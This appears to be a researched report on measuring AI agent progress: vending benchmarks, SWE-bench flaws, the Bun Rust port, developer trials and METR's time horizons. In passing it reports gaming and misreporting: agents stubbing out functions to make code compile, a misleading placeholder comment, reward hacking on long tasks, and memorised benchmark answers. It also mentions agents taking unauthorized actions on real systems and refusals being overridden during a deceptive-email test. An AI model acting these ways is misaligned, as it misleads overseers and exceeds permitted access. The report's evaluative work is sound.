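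| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation over three runs | Average shelf space filled | Yuan gained per dollar spent on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.4 | 34.1 | 89% | 1,117 |
| Inventory program | 211.0 | – | 65% | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.4 | 16.7 | 61% | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.9 | 27.2 | 82% | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.0 | 11.3 | 32% | 3,235 |
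| Kimi K3 | 91.5 | 41.8 | 42% | 1,920 |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs, and the other models lost to the program in all 12 of theirs. The losing models made different mistakes. Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but it left machines empty on a quarter of site-days while suitable products sat in the warehouse. DeepSeek kept its machines stocked but sometimes paid for a visit that couldn't earn back the fee, once to add just four items. In one run, Kimi K3 already had 2,158 units of a product that wasn't selling when it ordered 80 more.

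The agents also had trouble avoiding mistakes they had already corrected. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three in total. It corrected the order, then made the same four impossible requests five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on. Shi and colleagues warn that the weather, holidays and stock levels also changed, so the slower growth doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn.

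### A narrow gain or a harder test

The poor showing on AutoVend partly reflects a stronger baseline. The first Vending-Bench compared the models with one untrained person, while AutoVend compared them with a method designed for this kind of problem. All 15 runs also ended with more money than they started with, and even Kimi K3 more than doubled its capital on average. In February 2025, every model had some runs that failed, even with only one machine to manage. A harder test is therefore the better explanation for most of the gap, although AutoVend may also be easier to survive because it has no dishonest suppliers and a lower daily fee relative to the starting money.

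Some signs also point to a narrow gain. Vending-Bench 2 rewards persistent bargaining, which AutoVend leaves out, and an agent could get much better at bargaining while remaining poor at stock control. Results from the two tests can't yet be compared, because none of AutoVend's five models was in the top ten on Vending-Bench 2 in September.

The most useful comparison would run the same old and new models on both Vending-Bench 2 and AutoVend. If the newer models did better on both, AutoVend would just be the harder test. If they improved on Vending-Bench 2 but hardly at all on AutoVend, the gain would be narrow. Varying the number of AutoVend machines from one to 20, with the other rules fixed, would also help show why an agent loses to the inventory program. If it matches the program with one machine but falls behind with 20, it has trouble coordinating. If it loses even with one machine,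 it is bad at managing stock. Shi and colleagues plan to release AutoVend publicly, so other researchers could run both experiments.

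## Writing software: from Auto-GPT to coding agents in daily use

Agents' progress is most likely to have accelerated in programming, because a programming agent can run tests after each change and get an error message within seconds. An agent running a shop can order the wrong stock and see no consequence for weeks. Programming is also the main use of agents so far. In early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API, and no other field exceeded a few per cent, although counting calls gives more weight to work with many steps.

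### Auto-GPT and twelve realistic tasks

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT in March 2023. The user typed a role and up to five goals, such as finding the best-reviewed headphones under £100 and saving a report on them. At each step, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning, a short plan of subtasks, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search. The program ran the command and stored the result outside the context window. Before the next step, it fetched the stored results most similar to the latest exchange and added them to the prompt.

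In principle this loop could run for days, but it often repeated the same steps. Nothing outside the model checked whether a subtask was finished. An agent that had already compared three pairs of headphones might retrieve the original search results instead of its comparison, and so decide to search again. It also stored wrong results alongside correct ones. Voyager, two months later, kept only programs that had passed a check, but it is easier to check whether a Minecraft character has a pickaxe than whether a product report is good.

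METR tested the same kind of loop more carefully. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but consistently failed to overcome the difficulties that came up in complex tasks.

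In one run, the agent had to obtain a consenting student's university login with a deceptive email. It delegated the background research to a subagent with a fresh context but did not say which university the student attended. The subagent researched a different person with the same name, and the main agent used those findings to personalise the email. The main agent's instructions had included the university, so the failure came from the hand-over, which can lose details just as a compaction summary can.

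People gave these agents very little help. They vetted risky actions and overrode refusals, ten times in that run, but the text they substituted contained no information about the task. The agents of 2023 were already quite autonomous if judged only by how rarely a person had to help, but they couldn't finish anything hard.

Kinniment and colleagues expected that further training could produce much more competent agents and that better harnesses would help too. Their 12 tasks are of little use for measuring how fast agents improved, because people graded each run only as complete, partially complete or not complete. METR's later task suites, which record how long each task takes a skilled person, make it easier to compare agents from different years.

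### What SWE-bench scores measured

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced the benchmark SWE-bench in October 2023. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of a bug report or feature request and the project's code at the time. After the model changes the code, the benchmark runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the human programmers' fix and passed afterwards, and those that passed both before and after it. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The paper's best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45.

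Claude 2 was not working as an agent, because a search program chose the files and the model wrote its entire repair in one go without running anything. In 2024 the same research group's SWE-agent put GPT-4 Turbo in a loop with commands for searching, editing and running code. This harness raised the model's score from 1.3% to 12.5%, the first large gain on SWE-bench.

Later that year OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of them in November 2025. The rise from 1.96% to 80.9% therefore reflects better models, a new harness, and a set of problems that is easier to grade. It also can't show whether progress is speeding up, because any score capped at 100% has to flatten near the top.

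In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

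Together, these faults can make the benchmark measure memory rather than skill. Suppose a bug report asks for a clearer error message, but the tests check for a function called `format_error`, which the report never mentions. A competent programmer would choose some other name and fail. A model that saw the project's actual fix in training could reproduce the name and pass. OpenAI's percentage implies about 82 faulty problems. If nobody could solve those from the description alone, a model would need luck or memory of the fixes to score above about 84%.

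The faults also distort comparisons over time. Faulty tests understate every model's ability, but models that saw the answers in training score higher than they should, and newer models have had more opportunity to see them. Some of the later rise in scores may therefore not reflect greater ability. Even fair tests can pass fixes that a project's maintainers would reject.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

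Work that wasn't designed as a test avoids some of these problems. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Bun had memory leaks and crashes, partly because programmers must release memory by hand in Zig. Rust releases it automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such crashes.

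Sumner, who created Bun, is not a neutral source. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5. But outside evidence supports his claim that the result is in use. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program, which runs on Bun.

Sumner organised the job as about 50 workflows, each an automated loop for one kind of task:

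1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. A workflow then produced a table showing how long each stored value should stay in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. None of the resulting code worked yet.
3. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and 64 agents worked through them in parallel.
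4. Agents got individual commands running and then fixed failing tests. In two days, the number of test files that failed in Bun's automated builds fell from 972 to 23. The port passed the whole suite on all six platforms on 14 May.

At most stages, one agent made a change and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. A fourth agent applied their corrections.

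The process went wrong several times. Agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that undid or hid each other's work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions with errors with empty stubs, which compile but do nothing. Sumner responded by changing the instructions and restarting the loop instead of repairing the code by hand. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and making such changes.

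Several features made the job unusually suitable for agents. The old program specified what the new one should do, so the agents had few design decisions to make. The tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check the Rust version, and on one platform they made almost 1.4 million checks. The compiler listed specific errors that 64 agents could divide among themselves. The work could also be divided by file, and finished files stayed in place when an agent's context window was cleared. Few software projects begin with all of these advantages, and a new product has neither an old version nor a complete set of tests.

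The port is therefore weaker evidence of long-term coherence than its 11 days suggest. No single agent had to keep the whole job in its context, because the guide, the files, the workflows and Sumner, who knew the codebase well, held thousands of smaller jobs together. In one mistake that got through, an agent set a limit to a temporary value and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one, but no later phase did. The limit on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit.

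That was one of 19 known regressions, or things that worked until the port broke them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both updated the development server and checked the result. Zig always ran it, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version it builds for users, so the update disappeared too. The full test suite didn't cover any of the 19 faults, so it passed despite them. The team has since fixed all 19, and Sumner counts 128 older bugs that the new version no longer has.

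The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that the same port would have taken three engineers a year, but he also says they would never have attempted it. The saving is therefore partly hypothetical, and the stronger evidence of progress is that a project of this size became worth doing.

### How people use coding agents

Coding agents were already in ordinary use before the Bun port. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) dates their rapid adoption to the first half of 2025. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users now average 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

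Most of this use is far less autonomous than the port, since a typical turn lasts under a minute. Even the longest turns last around 45 minutes, while METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes from this contrast that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent runs.

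The reasons for stopping suggest another explanation for the gap. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). When Claude stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Test tasks usually come with complete instructions, but much of what an agent needs to know on a real project is in people's heads. Some of the unused autonomy may therefore be due to missing information, which more trust from users wouldn't supply. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself categorized the stops.

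Coding agents ask more questions on harder tasks, but humans check fewer of their individual steps. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On Anthropic's public interface, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. In 2026, agents also took unauthorized actions on real systems, which is evidence that they can act autonomously without being reliable.

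### Whether agents save programmers time

People are poor judges of how much time agents save them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most chose Cursor Pro, a programming tool, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. As Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, the developers expected to be 24% faster with AI and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster. The tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

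METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The results appear in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026):

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, in the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

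In less than a year, the returning developers went from losing time with AI to apparently saving it. Their task times fell from 119% to 82% of normal, which, taken at face value, means that AI's effect on their speed improved by a factor of about 1.45. But the intervals overlap, and the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who didn't.

The second trial also probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour gave them less reason to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent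 was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

METR considers it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". The more cautious reading fits the table better, since both intervals from the second trial are consistent with AI having no effect. "Acceleration" here means that people work faster with AI than without it, not that AI is improving at a rising rate.

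METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks by giving every participant the same one. They had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The two models were released about four months apart.

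That is a large gain, but it comes from a single task whose result a computer can measure, and the experiment had no group working without AI. The time limit also counted only the participants' own working time, so a model that could do more unattended had an advantage. This helps anyone short of time, but it isn't the same as doing the task more efficiently. Repeating the experiment with each new model would produce the dated series needed to judge whether progress is accelerating.

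### More code but few more releases

Finishing tasks sooner doesn't necessarily mean that more software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, as they adopted three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete assigned tasks on their own. The table shows how many times greater each measure of activity was after adoption.

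| Measure | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The usual summary, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, slightly exaggerates the contrast. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the independent agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases but still far larger.

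Developers may adopt a tool just when they are starting a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To reduce this bias, the researchers compared each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. As a check, they also ran the same analysis on programming tools without AI. The comparison is weaker than random assignment, but it covers far more people than METR's trials and doesn't depend on which tasks developers choose to submit.

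Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code and this human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing review. If the two have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

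With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights produce a similar ceiling. Agents could therefore get better at writing code at an accelerating rate while releases barely changed. Slow growth in releases limits how much the agents' improvement has been worth so far, but it is not evidence that they have stopped improving.

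The commit figures don't show acceleration from one kind of tool to the next either. Autocomplete multiplied commits by 1.4, agents working alongside developers by a further 1.7, and independent agents by a further factor of less than 1.2. But the last figure may rise as people learn to delegate larger jobs, and the researchers found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches.

The number of new apps has also risen since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four marketplaces studied. The additional apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

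Research inside companies found a similar bottleneck. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies, according to UA.News' *Study*, which relays an Ars Technica report. After the companies introduced coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but their rate of completing planned tasks and features didn't measurably change. Code changes took 49% longer to get from submission into the product. Reviewers also asked for corrections to nearly twice as large a share of submissions as before, which suggests that code quality caused some of the delay, though a shortage of reviewers could also have contributed.

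## METR's time horizon: how long a task agents can finish

Tests of programming agents don't stay useful long enough to show a change in the pace of progress. SWE-bench scores came close to their ceiling within about two years, and METR's trials with developers compare only a few generations of tools. METR's time horizon covers a longer period, from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026. It measures how long a task language models can finish, based on the time it would take a human. Lee thinks METR's chart, especially the result for Claude Opus 4.6, did a lot to create the impression that AI progress was accelerating.

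### From human times to a horizon

The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can score. METR turns them into a horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, the task counts as the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4.5, or 3 hours. A fourth person who tries and fails doesn't affect the figure.
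2. The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and on the amount of text. Three successes make a success rate of 50%. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to the agent's success against the logarithm of the human time.
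4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

With *t* for the human time, the curve can take this form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*k*)

*H* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *H*. *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's first result for Claude Opus 4.5 makes a convenient example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Both points lie on one curve, so they are enough to recover it. An 80% chance at 27 minutes requires (27 ÷ 289)^*k* to equal ¼, which makes *k* about 0.585. The rest of the curve follows:

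| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

The predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 71% for a one-hour task to 43% for an eight-hour task.

These times are how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. When an agent completes a task, it is typically several times faster than a person, partly because it can often write a program in one go. If an agent ran unattended for five hours on an easy job, we would learn nothing about its horizon.

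An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon, so much of the uncertainty is about which task it gets. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours

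In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. The first five rows of this table come from it. Opus 4.6 came out the following month. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the Mythos result as the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
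|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
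| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold. That is eight doublings in about three years, or one every four and a half months.

They were unevenly spaced. GPT-4o, which came out 14 months after GPT-4, had a horizon of only about five minutes. By December 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had reached 40 minutes, three doublings in seven months. That jump fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models follow a separate, higher trend line. But a one-time jump doesn't explain why growth stayed fast afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months, compared with the seven months METR had measured over the long run.

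### Which models belong in the trend

The horizon's growth rate depends on where the trend line begins. The next table gives METR's doubling times for its original tasks (TH1) and the enlarged set (TH1.1), with confidence intervals where METR published them. The last two columns extrapolate from each TH1.1 rate to show the yearly growth it implies and when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of human work, if it grew at that rate from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes.

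| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year | Horizon of one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | mid-2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

In both columns, a later start gives a faster rate, so the speed-up isn't just a product of the new tasks, although they make it look stronger. With the original tasks, the interval for models since 2023 overlaps heavily with the interval for the whole period, so a single steady rate could explain both. With the new tasks, the interval since 2023 lies just below the whole-period interval.

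That shift came from relatively small changes at the two ends of the trend line. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new set, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend, but it still considers the new set an improvement.

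METR also moved to new software for running the agents, which could also have affected the results. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software than in the new, and GPT-4o's horizon fell from about nine minutes to six. But on the new tasks, each of the three models METR ran in both had almost the same horizon in either, so the software can explain little of the steeper trend.

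There are further reasons not to rely on the 89-day doubling time. METR published no interval for it, and the intervals it did publish account for variation in which tasks were sampled, but not in which models companies happened to release. The long-run TH1.1 figure also uses the old results for its first three points, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. And anyone who picks 2024 as the starting year because growth looks faster from there will find a faster rate. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at only about tenfold a year, compared with the 17-fold implied by METR's 89 days.

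A fairer check uses models released after January 2026, by which time METR had published the three rates, so nobody could have chosen the starting year to fit these models. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the rates predict roughly 8.6, 11 and 15 hours for April 2026. Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours is closest to the prediction from the fastest rate. However, this is one model, and its horizon is at the edge of the measurable range.

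A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, offers similar evidence. The trend up to 2025 implied that the longest time horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she guessed 24 hours, to allow for a possible speed-up, and gave only a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours. She doesn't take that number literally, but in early March she concluded that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

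The fast rate might not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of what companies spend on computing, because an item that large can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. While the item is small, a company can multiply it many times over without much affecting the total. If this is right, the years since 2024 are a period of catching up, and extending the 89-day line to month-long tasks would be a mistake.

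There is also an argument for further acceleration. In his list of limitations for METR, Thomas Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the doublings would eventually have to come faster and faster. But he adds that there is little data on when or how sharply this would happen. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing only the assumption about this acceleration can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted the data since 2019 better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, but most of the fast growth came after that comparison.

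### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularization of its curves. Regularization is a penalty that keeps a fit from settling on extreme values. It affects the curve most where there are few results. For the newest models, those are the longest tasks, which is also where their horizons lie.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The doubling time for models since 2023 was about 129 days, almost the same as January's 131. The 17% cut equals about a quarter of a doubling, in a series that had gone through more than seven. So the correction is a good reason to distrust any single horizon estimate, but it barely weakens the case for acceleration since 2023. It matters more for claims about a few months. With the uncorrected estimate for Opus 4.6, the horizon would have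 grown by nearly one and a half doublings in the two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the error accounts for a noticeable part of that growth.

### Why the long tasks ran out

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks shorter than the horizon, which the agent mostly completes, and longer tasks, which it mostly fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ended, so its confidence interval stretched to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted the estimate was very uncertain.

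In its January revision, METR tried to keep its tasks long enough to measure new models by raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But on 8 May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

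Writing long tasks is expensive, and timing people on them costs even more. For a 16-hour task, METR has to pay a skilled programmer for two full days, preferably several programmers, and some of them will fail and yield no usable time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. The revision more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number with measured times fell from six to five.

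Agents also have more opportunities to cheat on long tasks. Metavert puts the share of illegitimate successes on tasks of eight hours or more at 16% or higher. If METR's reviewers missed many such cases, the longest horizons would be too high, especially for the newest models.

### The November 2026 update

METR's second set of tasks, TH2, addresses this shortage by including some that would take people far longer than those in the old set. Kinniment and colleagues published the first results on 20 November 2026, in an update that covers publicly available models. They reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

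That doubling time is much shorter than the long-run figure of 196 days, and it comes from tasks long enough to test the newest models properly. But it is longer than the 89 days that TH1.1 gave for models since 2024. If the two figures cover roughly the same models, the update supports the view that agents began improving faster around 2024, but gives no sign that progress has sped up again since. The difference doesn't show a slowdown either, because replacing TH1 with TH1.1 had already changed the doubling time by 20 days with no change in the models' abilities.

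The update also includes work that a program can't score, such as designing new evaluations, and accounts differ on how badly the models did at it. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, while other accounts use the milder phrase "borderline-useful". Both descriptions could be accurate if the best designs were almost usable.

A count of accepted designs will stay at zero while the designs improve, then rise suddenly once they are good enough, much as Claude's count of finished Pokémon games did. A graded score would show the improvement earlier. It would also help to know how many proposals from human researchers the same judges would accept, because most people may fail the standard too.

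The models were poor at scoring philosophical arguments, which is clearer evidence of weak judgment because METR could compare their scores with people's. But both tasks measured judgment at only one point in time. METR would have to repeat them with later models to find out whether judgment is improving more slowly than programming.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming Berkeley professor, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

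### Few human testers

Every time horizon depends on METR's figures for how long people take to do the tasks, and the writer Nathan Witkin objects that METR has too few testers for those figures to be trusted. METR concedes much of this, and Kwa acknowledges that some tasks have only an estimated time and that the others have only a few measured times each.

Other reasonable choices would also change the numbers. Kwa estimates that using an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric one would raise the average times by about 25%. METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but counting them as evidence that a task takes longer would also raise the times. Using faster testers, such as engineers at leading AI companies, would lower them.

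METR replies that errors of this kind hardly affect the doubling time, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the mistake would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. A reanalysis from November 2026 similarly found that the doubling times were robust and the absolute horizons less so.

However, an error that affects only the long tasks is more serious, and those are the tasks that mostly lack measured times. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could therefore be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. As a rough calculation, suppose the time estimates for long tasks are double the true values. Opus 4.5's horizon would then be 2 hours 40 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would stay at an hour because shorter tasks determined it. The doubling time between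 the two models would rise from 3.7 months to 6.4, and most of the acceleration in 2025 would disappear. Halving Mythos Preview's horizon in the same way would change the average doubling time since GPT-4 only from about four and a half months to five.

The evidence for long-run growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the recent speed-up. But METR could instead be underestimating how long its longest tasks take, in which case progress has sped up more than the chart shows.

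### Tasks that are tidier than real work

Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, stand alone and have a clear test of success, while most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge of what happened before. METR recommends comparing its two-hour tasks with two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project. That person would finish the same work faster, so METR's times probably exaggerate how useful an agent with a given horizon is to an established team.

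METR has also found that agents do worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. In *SWE-Lancer*, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success, even though price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. The result is awkward because the time horizon relies on longer jobs being harder for agents.

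The usual defence is that time horizons differ in length across kinds of work but grow at similar rates. METR found horizons in mathematics fairly close to those in software, while Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. If the growth rates are similar, an unrealistic set of tasks would overstate what agents can do today but still give roughly the right rate of progress. This defence works well for other tasks that a computer can score. It has much less support for work that requires judgment, because the November results are a first measurement and can't show a trend.

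METR's choice of tasks could also affect the trend. Like most people who build benchmarks, its researchers mainly write tasks that current models can't do but might manage within one or two years. Kwa acknowledges a possible selection bias. If the researchers are good at guessing what models will learn next, models will complete these tasks sooner than equally long tasks that nobody expected them to learn.

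### The 50% bar and higher reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects to the 50% success threshold. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. Opus 4.5's horizon was nearly five hours at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, which The Decoder noted was about the same as for older models.

Kwa agrees that a horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task. Where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, an agent might have to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its output is quick to check, as it is for code with good tests. Even then, doubling the horizon doesn't double the work people can delegate. The agent may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways that take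 a person longer to sort out.

The argument for using 50% is mainly statistical. The tasks contain enough successes and failures around that level to locate it, and METR finds very similar trends at 80%. But the 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula has only two adjustable numbers and the upper and lower parts of the curve can't move independently. If a new model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% crossing can move towards shorter tasks even though the model is no less reliable on them. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes may partly reflect this, so it is poor evidence that reliability had stopped improving.

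Time horizons at higher success rates cannot yet be measured. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure reflects the formula more than the model. Kwa estimates that actually measuring the 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, no agent could score above 98%, and the 99% horizon of every model would be zero.

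### Horizons measured inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges the chart's realism more directly by comparing horizons extrapolated from it with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's for the same models. He attributes the gap to the selection of tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out most of the messiness of real work. He also credits METR with understanding the gap and working to close it.

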